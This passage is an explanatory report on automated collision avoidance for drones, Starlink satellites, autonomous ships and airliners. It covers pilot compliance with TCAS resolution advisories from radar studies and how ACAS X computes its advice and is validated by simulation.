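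A turn also helps when the other aircraft is an airliner with TCAS II, because the airliner's crew will only climb, descend or level off. ACAS Xu still has to coordinate its vertical advice with the airliner's, for the reasons shown by the Überlingen collision. ACAS sXu does the same for small drones. It uses smaller distances when the other aircraft is also a small drone, because otherwise drones delivering parcels in the same district would constantly trigger each other's systems. A later section explains how the ACAS X family computes its advice.

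The remote pilot still has much to do. The system shows the pilot an approaching conflict, often a minute or more ahead, and the headings and altitudes that would keep the aircraft well clear. The pilot chooses a heading or altitude and, in controlled airspace, talks to the controller before maneuvering. If the maneuver does not resolve the conflict and a resolution advisory (RA) follows, the pilot may fly it, or the aircraft may do so automatically.

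The argument for an automatic response is stronger for an uncrewed aircraft than for an airliner, because its pilot's commands depend on a radio link. A signal relayed through a satellite 22,000 miles up takes about a quarter of a second to arrive, and the pilot sees the result another quarter of a second later. That delay is tolerable, but if the link is lost, only the aircraft can act. It therefore needs to be able to avoid a collision by itself, even if a person normally makes the decision.

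The evidence for these systems comes mostly from simulation and flight tests. No operator has published a service record for them comparable to Waymo's.

### Satellites that dodge automatically

Satellites are the clearest example of conflicts too numerous for people to handle. The US Space Force's 19th Space Defense Squadron keeps a catalogue of objects in orbit and checks it for predicted close approaches, which operators call conjunctions. Operators add their own predictions of where their satellites will be, with an estimate of each prediction's uncertainty. The squadron then sends warnings that give the time of closest approach, the expected miss distance and the uncertainty.

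From these the operator calculates a probability of collision. Suppose the two objects have a combined radius $R$, the expected miss distance is $d$, and the uncertainty in their relative position is $\sigma$ in each direction across their path. If $R$ is much smaller than $\sigma$, then

$$P \approx \frac{R^2}{2\sigma^2}\,e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$$

With a combined radius of 10 metres and an uncertainty of 200 metres, an expected miss distance of 400 metres gives a collision probability of about 1 in 5,900. At 800 metres, it is about 1 in 2.4 million.

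The usual industry rule is to manoeuvre if the probability of collision exceeds 1 in 10,000, which would cover only the first case. Satellites in Starlink, SpaceX's internet network, would manoeuvre in both. SpaceX (2026) puts its threshold at 3 in 10 million, about 330 times stricter, in its half-yearly report to the US communications regulator.

The same report lists 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026. The older generation of satellites made about 36 each per year and the newer generation about 46. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* gives 148,696 for the previous half-year, bringing the year's total to over 355,000. Starlink satellites plan and carry out these manoeuvres automatically. In the later half-year they made more than a thousand a day, too many for any team to examine carefully.

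The rise in manoeuvres does not measure danger directly. Discussing an earlier report, de Selding noted in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that SpaceX had lowered its threshold, which produces more manoeuvres even if traffic stays the same. Nearly all of the manoeuvres are also unnecessary in hindsight. If each approach had only just met the threshold, the 207,152 manoeuvres together would have prevented an average of 0.06 collisions, or about one every eight years. The true figure is probably higher, because some approaches were much riskier.

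Such a ratio of false alarms would be unworkable in a cockpit, because crews would stop believing the alerts long before the first real one. An automated satellite responds the same way however many false alarms came before, so leaving avoidance to the machine removes one of the main drawbacks of a cautious threshold. Each manoeuvre uses only a little fuel and makes everyone else's predictions somewhat less accurate, whereas a collision can leave thousands of fragments that threaten other satellites for years.

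The calculation depends on accurate data, however. In the example above, an operator who claimed an uncertainty of 50 metres instead of 200 would make the 400-metre approach look safe. SpaceX complains that other operators understate their uncertainty in this way. It also says that some predicted paths are physically impossible for the satellite concerned, that some operators change course without telling anyone, and that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither predictions nor contact details. SpaceX has a commercial interest in stricter rules for its competitors, but its complaints are plausible, and no amount of automation on its own satellites would fix these problems.

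Two satellites that can both move, like two airliners, may dodge the same way if neither operator knows the other's plan. TCAS II coordinates airliners' moves by radio within a second or so. Satellites have no universal equivalent, so operators agree in advance who will move, and it is usually SpaceX. Outside special agreements, other operators' satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in the half-year.

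When another satellite is climbing or descending through Starlink's orbits, the two operators typically take turns being responsible for avoidance. The other satellite is responsible for moving while the conjunction is still far off, and Starlink takes over as it gets close. If the first manoeuvre fails or does too little, Starlink can still move, and the operators don't have to phone each other. This works because orbital conflicts give hours or days of notice, whereas aircraft half a minute apart would not have time to take turns.

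### A crewless ship still has a master

Ships have plenty of time too, but regulators have been less willing to take people out of the decision. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) explains that the code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary while governments try it out. The IMO plans to adopt a binding version by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

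IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) contains text that allows software to handle collision avoidance, provided the ship follows the ordinary collision regulations, acts in good time and does not create a new danger by avoiding the first. But it also says that every ship should have a human master who is responsible for it at all times, "regardless of the mode of operation", and who has the means to intervene.

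The master may work from a control centre on land, but if anyone is on board, the master should be too. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at any moment, and each needs enough time to understand the situation before taking over. The override should be simple, work independently of the navigation system, and give control immediately.

The code therefore places an autonomous ship at acting with an override on the scale of authority, even when the ship has no crew. Under the code, crew and remote operators should also "always be able and prepared to take over" from the software without putting the task at risk, which Bainbridge doubted people could do. The code says that watchkeeping duties should be designed to keep people attentive, but it does not explain how. The *Solong*'s captain was on the bridge of the ship he was responsible for, and even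 that did not keep him attentive enough. A master watching a quiet screen on land would have less to keep him alert.

The override also depends on a data link. If a ship leaves its approved operating conditions, for example because the link has degraded too far, the code requires it to enter a "fallback state" that its designers have defined and tested in advance. A ship may need several of these, because stopping or holding position might be suitable in open water but dangerous in a busy channel. Until someone regains control, the ship operates on its own, whatever the code says about its master. Its safety then depends on whether the software classifies the situation accurately enough to choose the right fallback, which the Cruise car's software failed to do.

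## How pilots and controllers respond to alerts

The new maritime code relies on a master who is always ready to take over from the software. Aviation has much more evidence on whether people respond as designers expect, because radar records both the resolution advisories (RAs) that crews receive and how their aircraft then move. Pilots often respond more weakly than TCAS II's designers assumed, and some do not respond at all.

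### A year of European radar

When TCAS II issues an RA, the aircraft's transponder reports it to radar stations on the ground. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used these reports in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, a study for EUROCONTROL of 12 months of traffic over the busiest part of Europe. The recordings covered more than nine million flight hours and contained 1,256 first RAs, or about one every 7,200 hours. Michalski and Drozdowski excluded corrupted records and RAs that lasted less than eight seconds, which gave pilots too little time to respond, and were left with 1,176 RAs.

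They scored the responses in two ways. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed at a fixed moment with the speed the RA required. Method B checks whether the vertical speed has changed as much as it should have by then, assuming the pilot takes five seconds to react and then accelerates at 0.25 g. The table gives the share of correct responses.

| First RA | A, 8 seconds | A, 12 seconds | B, 8 seconds | B, 12 seconds |
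|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 22% | 21% | 30% | 21% |
| Descend | 25% | 31% | 34% | 31% |
| Level off, usually from a descent | 42% | 68% | 69% | 68% |
| Level off, usually from a climb | 44% | 58% | 62% | 57% |
| All scored | 37.9% | 55.1% | 55.0% | 53.7% |

Airbus quotes 58.7%, a figure from an earlier edition. Revisions after the first edition removed duplicate encounters, corrected some calculations and added method B. The figures here are from edition 2.2. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary page last updated in March 2025, still gives the same overall results.

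The two methods disagree most at eight seconds after the instruction. Suppose a pilot climbing at 2,100 feet per minute is told to level off and responds five seconds later at 0.25 g, which changes vertical speed by about 480 feet per minute every second. Three seconds after that, the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute. Under method A, this can count as flying the wrong way, even though the pilot is responding as TCAS II assumes. Method A put 34% of responses in that category, compared with 1% for method B. Michalski and Drozdowski think method A probably overcounts wrong-way responses, but they want recorded flight data before deciding which method is better.

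By 12 seconds the overall scores are nearly the same. Almost all of method A's improvement comes from level-off RAs, where correct responses rise from 43% to 63%, compared with a rise from 24% to 26% for climb and descend RAs together.

Level-off RAs are a poor test of whether pilots follow RAs, because they usually come when an aircraft is approaching its cleared altitude quickly and the pilot is about to level off anyway. A climb or descend RA more often requires a maneuver the pilot had not planned, and by either method, at most about a third of pilots flew one correctly.

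### Weak responses

Some of the other two thirds did respond to the instruction, but weakly. Method B counts weak responses separately, defining them as those in which the aircraft moves the right way but too slowly or by too little. Eight seconds after the 270 climb and descend RAs, 31% of pilots were responding correctly, 39% weakly and 23% not at all. About 3% were moving the wrong way, and another 3% were overdoing the manoeuvre.

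SESAR's reference case, in which 20% of pilots ignored their RAs, therefore looks about right for non-response. But SESAR also assumed that everyone else responded perfectly, which is too generous. A weak response provides some protection, since a pilot who climbs at half the required rate gains half the height, but few pilots improved their response later. Among those whose climb RA was still active at 12 seconds, 78% were responding the same way as at eight seconds.

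Pilots did worst when an RA told them to leave level flight. Of 22 who were flying level when they received a climb RA, two responded correctly and 15 did not respond. Pilots who were already climbing did better, with 40% responding correctly, perhaps partly because they had less to change.

In the closest encounters, aircraft tended to pass closer together vertically when pilots did not respond to an RA. Michalski and Drozdowski looked at encounters in which the aircraft passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. The seven pilots who followed a climb or descend RA passed at least 327 feet above or below the other aircraft. For the 26 who did not respond, the vertical gap averaged less than 300 feet, and the smallest was 24 feet. The samples are small, and other factors, such as the other aircraft's manoeuvres, also affected the distances.

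Reversed RAs leave pilots the least time to correct a mistake, but they are rare. Of the 169 second RAs that Michalski and Drozdowski scored, five were reversals. Eight seconds after the reversal, two pilots were responding correctly, one too weakly, one too strongly and one in the wrong direction. Five cases are too few to establish a rate, but they give no reason to expect pilots to do better when the danger is greatest.

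Airline crews responded correctly more often than other crews. By method B, 59% of their responses were correct, compared with 40% for business aircraft crews. Differences between Airbus and Boeing aircraft were too small to be meaningful.

### What the radar misses

The radar system updated its tracks every four seconds, so it could not time an RA precisely. Its software also smoothed the altitudes. The system could not measure compliance with 144 RAs that only prohibited certain vertical speeds, because the transponder's message did not include the limits.

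Radar cannot show why a pilot did not respond to an alert. The pilot may have had the other aircraft in sight, been close to the ground or missed the instruction. Radar also cannot show whether a person or the autopilot flew the manoeuvre. Recorded flight data could show some of this, but airlines rarely share it, for commercial and legal reasons.

Using 14 days of radar data, Michalski and Drozdowski found TCAS II out of service, switched off or missing on 1,715 of 122,068 airline flights (1.4%). On another 696 flights (0.6%), it was in a mode that gives traffic advisories (TAs) but no RAs. They counted only periods of at least five minutes. For the TA-only mode, they also counted only periods above about 10,000 feet, because crews sometimes choose that mode for parallel approaches.

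The researchers believe most of the TA-only flights resulted from crews selecting the wrong mode. The mistake is easy to miss because the display still shows nearby traffic. However, 123 of the 414 aircraft involved were in that mode on more than one day, which suggests a technical fault. Fourteen aircraft reported TCAS II out of service on every day of the study, which lasted longer than the ten days European rules generally allow for such an outage.

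### American monitoring

A larger US study used a less demanding definition of compliance. In *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, Londner and Moss (2018) of MIT Lincoln Laboratory examined 80,955 climb and descend RAs from 2008 to 2016. They counted a pilot as responding if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, although the RA requires 1,500. Even by this measure, pilots responded to only 56% of the RAs, or 62% when approaches to parallel runways were excluded.

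American pilots may decline an RA if they can definitely see the other aircraft and keep safely apart from it, so a pilot who didn't respond had not necessarily broken the rules. The response rate also varied widely with the situation. In one common case, pilots descending to one of two parallel runways received an RA to climb. Following it would probably have meant abandoning the landing, and only about 4% responded. When pilots in a similar position received an RA to descend, nearly 100% were counted as responding because they were already descending fast enough. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on how often an RA matches what the pilot was already doing.

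Many RAs in the United States also involve aircraft that are a normal distance apart. Olszta and Olson (2011), in *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories*, examined 36,689 RAs around five large urban areas. In about 66% of them, the aircraft passed roughly 500 feet apart vertically, a standard separation between airliners and aircraft flying by sight. TCAS II's vertical threshold is at least 600 feet, so it issues an RA in these encounters whenever the aircraft are also close enough horizontally. Another 7% came from aircraft levelling off 1,000 feet apart.

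Nearly three quarters of the RAs were therefore probably linked to ordinary, safe procedures. But only about 15% of these were instructions to climb or descend. Most were instructions to keep the present vertical speed within limits or to reduce it. Olszta and Olson also defend the RAs at 500 feet, because there is very little time to react if one aircraft suddenly climbs or descends.

### Pilots' reasons

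EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) includes survey responses from 3,800 pilots across 90 countries. Just over a third had received an RA in the previous five years. From their answers, EUROCONTROL estimated that pilots did not follow about 11% of RAs. Earlier estimates had ranged from 1% to 35%.

The survey's 11% is much lower than the radar figures. Some pilots may not have wanted to admit breaking the rules, even though the survey was voluntary. Most of the gap is more likely due to weak responses, since a pilot who climbs at 800 feet per minute instead of 1,500 may believe he followed the RA.

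Only 131 answers gave a reason for not following a resolution advisory (RA). The most common, at 45%, was that the pilot had seen the other aircraft or was avoiding it by sight. In 15% the RA ended before the pilot could respond, and in 11% the aircraft was too close to the ground. Six pilots did not trust the system, and five followed a controller's contrary instruction. EUROCONTROL thought about 38% of the reasons might be legitimate, but did not accept seeing the other aircraft as one of them.

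Nearly half of the resolution advisories that pilots did not follow came below 3,000 feet, compared with 13.5% of those they followed. This fits the idea that pilots rely on their eyes near airports. However, the radar study also found poor compliance at high altitude, where other aircraft are harder to see in time, so visual contact cannot fully explain why pilots do not follow advisories.

*TCAS RA Survey*, a web page about the study, describes two incidents from 2011 in which crews did not follow a climb RA. In November, a Finnair Boeing 757 kept descending despite the RA, and its crew reported having the other aircraft, also a 757, in sight throughout. The other crew had obeyed their own RA to descend, and TCAS II had to reverse that RA to a climb. In June, a business jet's crew over Switzerland followed a controller's instruction to descend during a climb RA, the same conflict as at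 Überlingen. Their aircraft passed an Airbus 50 feet away vertically and 0.6 nautical miles away horizontally. Investigators could not explain why this experienced crew followed the controller instead of the RA.

### Why an average response rate misleads

Engineers often simulate non-compliance by giving every encounter the same probability of a response. Londner and Moss tested this shortcut on almost four million simulated encounters. They compared a flat response rate of 66% with rates that varied with the situation, as in the radar records, but also averaged 66%.

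The risk ratio was higher with varying response rates than with a flat rate, by 21% when both aircraft had TCAS II and by 11% when only one did. The flat rate understated the risk because it assumed too many responses in the encounters where a response mattered most.

To see how this happens, suppose that 100 head-on encounters will all become near mid-air collisions (NMACs) unless the pilot responds. Suppose also that only ten of another 100 encounters would become NMACs without a response, and that a response always prevents an NMAC.

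| Encounters | NMACs with no response | Pilots who respond | NMACs at these rates | NMACs at a flat 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 head-on | 100 | 50% | 50 | 35 |
| 100 likely misses | 10 | 80% | 2 | 3.5 |
| All 200 | 110 | 65% on average | 52 | 38.5 |

The true number is 35% higher than the flat rate predicts. In general, if $p$ is the probability of a response and $b$ is how much a response lowers the risk, the average reduction in risk is

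$$\overline{pb} = \bar p\,\bar b + \operatorname{Cov}(p,b)$$

A simulation that assumes pilots respond to alerts at the same rate in every encounter does not account for how their response rate varies with the benefit of responding. It underestimates the collision risk when pilots respond less often in the encounters where responding would help most, and would overestimate it if they responded more often in those encounters.

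The 21% figure may be too high. The simulated encounters in which a response helped most were mainly head-on, but the response rates came from recorded encounters that included aircraft on parallel tracks, whose pilots could probably see each other and safely ignore the RA. Pilots might respond more readily to a real head-on threat, but the radar records contain too few such encounters to show whether they do.

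### Too much trust and too little

Bainbridge doubted that people could monitor automation well, and a later experiment measured how poorly they can do it. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers steer a cursor and manage fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored a set of gauges for faults. The volunteers also had to catch any faults the system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

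Volunteers with the constant system caught about 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for those with the changing one. When watching the gauges was their only task, people caught nearly all the failures. So they were able to see failures, but they stopped checking a predictable system when they had other work. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the later research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that this happens to experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not prevent it.

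For a pilot with TCAS II, the equivalent failure is an alert that never comes. A crew that has left the system in TA-only mode is in much the same position as the volunteers, because everything looks normal and they are busy flying the aircraft. They may not notice the wrong mode themselves, which is a reason for the equipment to warn them clearly.

False alerts might cause the opposite problem by making people stop trusting the system. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for this effect among American air traffic controllers. They analysed 495 conflict alerts from five control centres, along with the aircraft's tracks and the controllers' responses. About 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% to 58% between centres.

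Controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more alerts, but there was no sign that they ignored more real ones or responded more slowly. They had often acted before the alert. They seem to have used the alerts to check their own picture of the traffic, as those who want operators to make the decision would hope.

This result may not carry over to pilots. Controllers watch the traffic continuously and usually have more time to judge an alert, while an RA may be a crew's first sign of danger. Laboratory studies are also less reassuring. Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined 20 of them in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* and found that aids less than about 70% reliable tended to be worse than no aid. But experiments with volunteers, who have little to lose by ignoring an alarm, probably exaggerate how quickly professionals stop responding to one.

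### Training, fewer alerts or automatic response

Supporters of binding RAs can argue that low compliance calls for better training, and there is evidence that crews can respond in time. In *Pilots' Use of a Traffic Alert and Collision-Avoidance System (TCAS II)*, Chappell, Billings and colleagues (1989) had airline crews fly eight short flights each in a Boeing 727 simulator. The crews with TCAS II generally responded within the time it allows, and no aircraft came within 200 feet vertically and 1,000 feet horizontally of another. Their main mistake was manoeuvring more than they needed to. However, they had trained the afternoon before and knew they were testing a collision-avoidance system, whereas an airline pilot may go years without an RA.

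Training could be more realistic. In EUROCONTROL's survey, 58% of pilots who had not followed an RA said they received advance warning of RAs in simulator sessions, compared with 46% of those who had followed one. Airlines that surprise their pilots may also train them better in other ways, so the difference does not prove that surprise helps. Pilots also reported little practice with the rarer RAs, and none reported practising a reversal.

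There is little evidence that pilots ignore RAs because they have seen too many unnecessary ones, so this is a weak reason to reduce alerts. Only six of the 131 reasons were distrust of the system, and most pilots in the survey had not received an RA in five years. A better reason to remove unnecessary climb and descend RAs is that some pilots on parallel approaches have good grounds for ignoring them. If ignoring an RA is sometimes sensible, it is harder to persuade crews that they must always obey RAs.

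Radar data showed that pilots responded weakly or not at all to 62% of climb and descend RAs. An autopilot that flies the RA could correct nearly all of these cases if the crew left it on. It would help least with pilots who see another aircraft and decide to avoid it themselves, because they can switch the autopilot off.

Those pilots also make it hardest to argue that the crew should have the final decision. Some of them were surely right that they would pass clear of the other aircraft, though neither the survey nor the radar can show how many. But ICAO's warning that a pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft still applies to them. The case for a pilot veto is stronger near the ground. Being close to the ground accounted for 14 of the 131 reasons, and a machine acting alone would need to recognise those situations itself.

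## How good the advice is: the safety record in the air and the design of ACAS X

If an autopilot flew every resolution advisory (RA) correctly, most of the remaining risk would come from the advice itself and the surveillance behind it. The collision record provides some evidence of how good that advice is, but it also reflects everything else that has changed in aviation alongside TCAS II. Simulation isolates the system's effect, but only for the encounters and pilot behavior that engineers model.

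### The record since 1970

Jet airliners now fly more than 75 million hours a year, eight times as many as in 1970, while their rate of mid-air collisions has fallen by a factor of nearly 100, according to Katz and colleagues. The rate today is about one collision in 650 million hours, or one every nine years or so. The January 2025 collision over Washington, between a regional jet and an army helicopter, came after nine years without one anywhere in the world. Because the rate is based on so few accidents, one more in those nine years would have roughly doubled it.

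Extra traffic should have raised the collision rate. If aircraft flew at random, eight times as many in the same airspace would mean about eight times as many collisions per flight hour. On that crude assumption, safety measures offset an eightfold increase and also cut the rate by a factor of 100.

TCAS II can't explain all of this improvement, because airlines did not fit it widely until the mid-1990s. Controllers' radar began to show altitude in the 1970s, which made conflict alerts on the ground possible. In the 1980s a new kind of transponder let radar query aircraft one at a time, so it could track them in crowded airspace. Training and procedures improved too. All of these reduce the number of conflicts that reach the last layer of protection. Katz and colleagues call TCAS II an important contributor but do not estimate its share of the improvement.

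One way to estimate that share is simulation, which produced the eightfold and 62-fold reductions in risk mentioned earlier. EUROCONTROL cites a more cautious European study from 2002, which found that fitting TCAS II cut an aircraft's own risk by a factor of more than three, however many other aircraft carried it. The effect in service is probably well below 62-fold, because so many crews respond weakly or not at all.

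The collision rate for private and other non-airline flying in the United States is 160 times the airline rate. This gap does not measure the benefit of TCAS II, because the two kinds of flying differ in more than equipment. Most non-airline aircraft lack collision-avoidance equipment, but their pilots also rely much more on looking out of the window and often fly in crowded airspace around airports.

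Some collisions happened because the crews received no advice. In November 1996 a Boeing 747 and an Ilyushin cargo aircraft collided near Charkhi Dadri in India, killing 349 people. Neither had TCAS, and the accident helped persuade ICAO to require it worldwide. In September 2006 a Boeing 737 and an Embraer business jet, both with TCAS II, collided over Brazil while flying toward each other at the same altitude. The Embraer's transponder had stopped working without the crew noticing. As a result, the Boeing's TCAS could not detect the Embraer, and the Embraer's own TCAS was on standby. All 154 people on the Boeing died. ACAS Xa, the airliner version of ACAS X, now warns the crew if the transponder stops working in flight.

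### From rules to a table of costs

Changing one of TCAS II's many rules can alter its advice in encounters the engineers were not considering. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, note that version 7.1 contained only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate. The FAA began formal research on a replacement in 2009.

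For ACAS X, engineers specify how aircraft and pilots tend to behave and how bad each outcome would be. A computer then works out the best advice for every situation. In the airliner version, five quantities define a situation, or state:

- the difference in height between the two aircraft
- the vertical speed of one's own aircraft
- the vertical speed of the other aircraft
- the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally
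- the advice already in force.

A climb or descent hardly affects the horizontal paths, so the designers reduced the horizontal information to a single time to keep the table to a manageable size. Versions that can advise turns also have a second table, with detailed horizontal variables and a single time for the vertical information.

The model then gives probabilities for what happens in the next second. The other aircraft speeds up or slows its climb or descent at random, with small changes more likely than large ones. The pilot has a fixed chance of starting to respond in each second, so the delay is random too. If the average delay were five seconds, about one pilot in nine would still not have started after ten seconds. TCAS II assumes that the pilot always starts after exactly five seconds.

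Finally, the engineers set the costs. A collision costs a great deal, while issuing an RA, strengthening it or reversing it costs much less. If $C(s,a)$ is the immediate cost of giving advice $a$ in state $s$, and $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ comes next, the total expected cost is

$$Q(s,a)=C(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\min_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

The last term is the cost of continuing with the best advice from then on. To calculate it, the computer starts at the moment when the aircraft would meet, when each state has a known cost, and works backwards one step at a time. This method is called dynamic programming. The aircraft carries the finished table of costs, so in flight it only has to look up the nearest entries, interpolate between them and pick the advice with the lowest cost.

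### A two-step example

Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 100 and an alert a penalty of 1. Just before the aircraft meet, they can be in a dangerous state A or a fairly safe state B.

| | Cost of staying silent | Cost of alerting |
|---|---|---|
| State A | 30 (30% risk of collision) | 6 (5% risk, plus the alert) |
| State B | 0.4 (0.4% risk) | 1.1 (0.1% risk, plus the alert) |

The best choice is to alert in A and stay silent in B, so the costs to carry backwards are 6 and 0.4. One step earlier, an alert costs 2 in total, made up of 1 for the alert and 1 for a remaining 1% risk. If the system waits instead and state A follows with probability 0.1, the expected cost is

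$$0.1\times 6+0.9\times 0.4=0.96$$

This is less than 2, so the system waits. If the probability of A is 0.5, the expected penalty for waiting is $0.5\times 6+0.5\times 0.4=3.2$, so the system alerts at once. It switches from waiting to alerting when the probability of A reaches about 29%.

The 29% threshold follows from the costs and probabilities, not from a rule someone wrote, so it changes when they do. If the cost assigned to a collision were 1,000 instead of 100, the expected cost in state B would be 4 for staying silent and 2 for alerting, so the system would alert even in state B. Choosing the costs therefore means judging how many unnecessary alerts are worth accepting to prevent a collision.

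The same reasoning leads to some behavior that looks odd at first. In a simplified example by Katz and colleagues, the system waits to give advice when two aircraft in level flight are at nearly the same height and still some distance apart, because it is not yet clear which will end up higher. It also gives no advice in the last moments before a collision if neither a climb nor a descent could prevent it, since an alert would then add a penalty without reducing the risk.

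### Uncertain measurements and several aircraft

The aircraft's measurements contain errors, so its exact state is always uncertain. TCAS II works from a single best estimate, while ACAS X keeps a set of possible states, each with a probability, and averages the penalties in the table across them.

In the example above, suppose the measurements give a 20% chance of state A and an 80% chance of state B. The average cost is $0.2\times30+0.8\times0.4=6.32$ for staying silent and $0.2\times6+0.8\times1.1=2.08$ for alerting. ACAS X would therefore alert, whereas a system that simply assumed the more likely state, B, would stay silent. With these costs, ACAS X would alert whenever the chance of A is above about 3%.

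ACAS X can also use ADS-B, the satellite-derived positions that other aircraft broadcast, which are more precise than its own bearing measurements. But it bases an RA on a broadcast position only after checking that position by radio query. If the check fails, it uses its own measurements instead.

Some requirements are hard to build into the table, so the software adds penalties during the flight. For example, it penalises a descent near the ground and any manoeuvre that conflicts with a coordination message from the other aircraft. Turns are more complicated to coordinate than climbs and descents. Two aircraft meeting head-on should both turn right or both turn left, but if one is overtaking the other, they should turn in opposite directions. ACAS Xu, for uncrewed aircraft, has a separate table to select the coordination message.

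If there are several other aircraft, the system judges each possible manoeuvre by its worst result against any one of them, then picks the manoeuvre whose worst result is least bad. Katz and colleagues give the example of an aircraft with one intruder on each side at the same distance. Turning left and turning right are equally bad, so the system doesn't tell the aircraft to turn.

### Fifteen months of tuning

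A table is optimal only for the costs used to compute it, and the early costs were poorly chosen. Holland and colleagues describe nine versions that engineers produced over 15 months. The first reversed its RAs nearly five times as often as TCAS II. In one encounter it changed direction ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. In response, the engineers raised the cost of a reversal and made the cost of a second one infinite.

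The first three versions of ACAS X issued fewer alerts than TCAS II but more instructions to climb or descend. The engineers therefore added a penalty that grew with the difference between the aircraft's vertical speed and the speed the advice required. This favoured gentler advice, such as levelling off.

By 2013 the prototype's risk ratio was 1.48%, compared with 3.60% for TCAS II, a reduction of 59%. The prototype induced half as many near mid-air collisions (NMACs). It also issued 59% fewer alerts according to the paper's abstract and summary table, though the main text gives 50%. It gave 28% fewer instructions to climb or descend and reversed its instructions about two-thirds less often. It strengthened them 6% more often, because it started with the mildest advice that seemed safe and made it stronger if necessary.

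Much of the reduction in alerts came from ordinary traffic. When two level aircraft meet head-on with 500 feet between them vertically, TCAS II always alerts and the prototype did not. However, the engineers counted alerts by replaying more than 100,000 encounters that an FAA programme had recorded when TCAS II issued RAs. Such a sample shows which alerts a new system removes, but not any it adds in encounters where TCAS II did not alert.

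### Results for the standard version

The finished ACAS Xa was still safer than TCAS II, but by a much smaller margin than the prototype. The table gives the changes from TCAS II, with EUROCONTROL's figures for the finished version.

| | Prototype, US, 2013 | Finished version, US | Finished version, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | −59% | −20% | −16% to −24% |
| Number of RAs | −59% | −65% | about −60% |

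The European range depends on whether the other aircraft broadcast their positions. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Avoiding airborne collisions by improving surveillance data in the cockpit* reports an improvement of up to 16% when every aircraft has the new system.

Different studies tested the prototype and the finished version, which ran different software, so the drop from 59% to 20% may have several causes. One may be the tuning. The 2013 team scored its versions on the US encounter model and used the results to adjust the next one, and repeated tuning against one test tends to raise the score on that test more than it improves performance elsewhere.

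The European study found a larger benefit when one pilot did not follow the RA, with ACAS Xa about 47% safer than TCAS II. Because many pilots respond poorly to RAs, this may matter more in service than the gain when both crews comply.

ACAS Xa performed worse than TCAS II in a few respects. Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, TCAS II protected better when both aircraft were equipped, though the difference was about a tenth the size of the overall gain. ACAS Xa caused more vertical deviations of over 300 feet. In encounters with an unequipped aircraft, it failed to give a traffic advisory (TA) at least five seconds before the RA in 104 cases, compared with 71 for TCAS II, so more crews would have had little time to prepare. It was at least partly outside the limits on two of SESAR's ten most important acceptance criteria.

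A separate extension, ACAS Xo, deals with planned close encounters such as parallel approaches, where pilots sometimes have good reason to ignore an RA. The pilot can select one aircraft and either switch off alerts for it or, on approaches to runways at least 3,000 feet apart, apply modified alerting logic. Protection from all other aircraft continues. Pilots can therefore act on what they see before an alert, when there is time to think, instead of overruling an RA after it is issued. But selecting the wrong aircraft removes protection from that aircraft. As of April 2025, Europe had no approved procedures for using ACAS Xo.

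### Encounters made from radar data

The risk ratios above depend on statistical models of close encounters. For the US model, researchers collected nine months of radar tracks from most of the continental United States, found the close encounters in them and measured features such as height, speed and rate of turn.

They then fitted two linked sets of probabilities, one for how an encounter starts and the other for how it changes from second to second. The model has to preserve the connections between variables. Aircraft at high altitude usually fly faster, for example, so drawing height and speed independently would produce unrealistic encounters. The movements of two aircraft are also related if controllers are handling both, so the model generates them together. It can generate each track separately for aircraft flying by sight without a controller.

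Simulating encounters at random wastes most of the effort, because so few end in a near mid-air collision (NMAC). If the probability of an NMAC were one in a billion, a billion simulations would produce one on average. An estimate with an error of about 10% requires around 100 NMACs, and therefore around 100 billion simulations.

Importance sampling reduces the work by simulating dangerous encounters more often than they occur and then correcting for it. If an encounter $x$ has probability $p(x)$ in the model and $q(x)$ in the test, each NMAC it produces counts as

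$$w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Suppose that 1% of encounters are of a dangerous type, and engineers make that type half of the 10,000 encounters they simulate. If the test produces 100 NMACs, all of this type, each is given a weight of $0.01/0.5=0.02$. The estimated NMAC rate is then $100\times0.02/10{,}000$, or one in 5,000 encounters. Ordinary sampling would have produced about two NMACs in 10,000 runs, too few for a useful estimate. The estimate can still be misleading if the engineers overlook a dangerous type of encounter and rarely simulate it.

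### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing shows engineers what the remaining failures look like, which a risk ratio doesn't. To cause these failures, a second program controls everything uncertain in the simulation, such as the other aircraft's movements, and learns from repeated attempts which combinations lead to an NMAC.

Any system will fail if the circumstances are bad enough, so the program looks for the most probable route to failure. If $x_t$ is what happens by chance at time $t$, it tries to maximise

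$$\sum_t \log p(x_t)$$

among the sequences that end in an NMAC. A sequence of slightly unusual events can score better than a single freak manoeuvre, and it is more useful to the designers.

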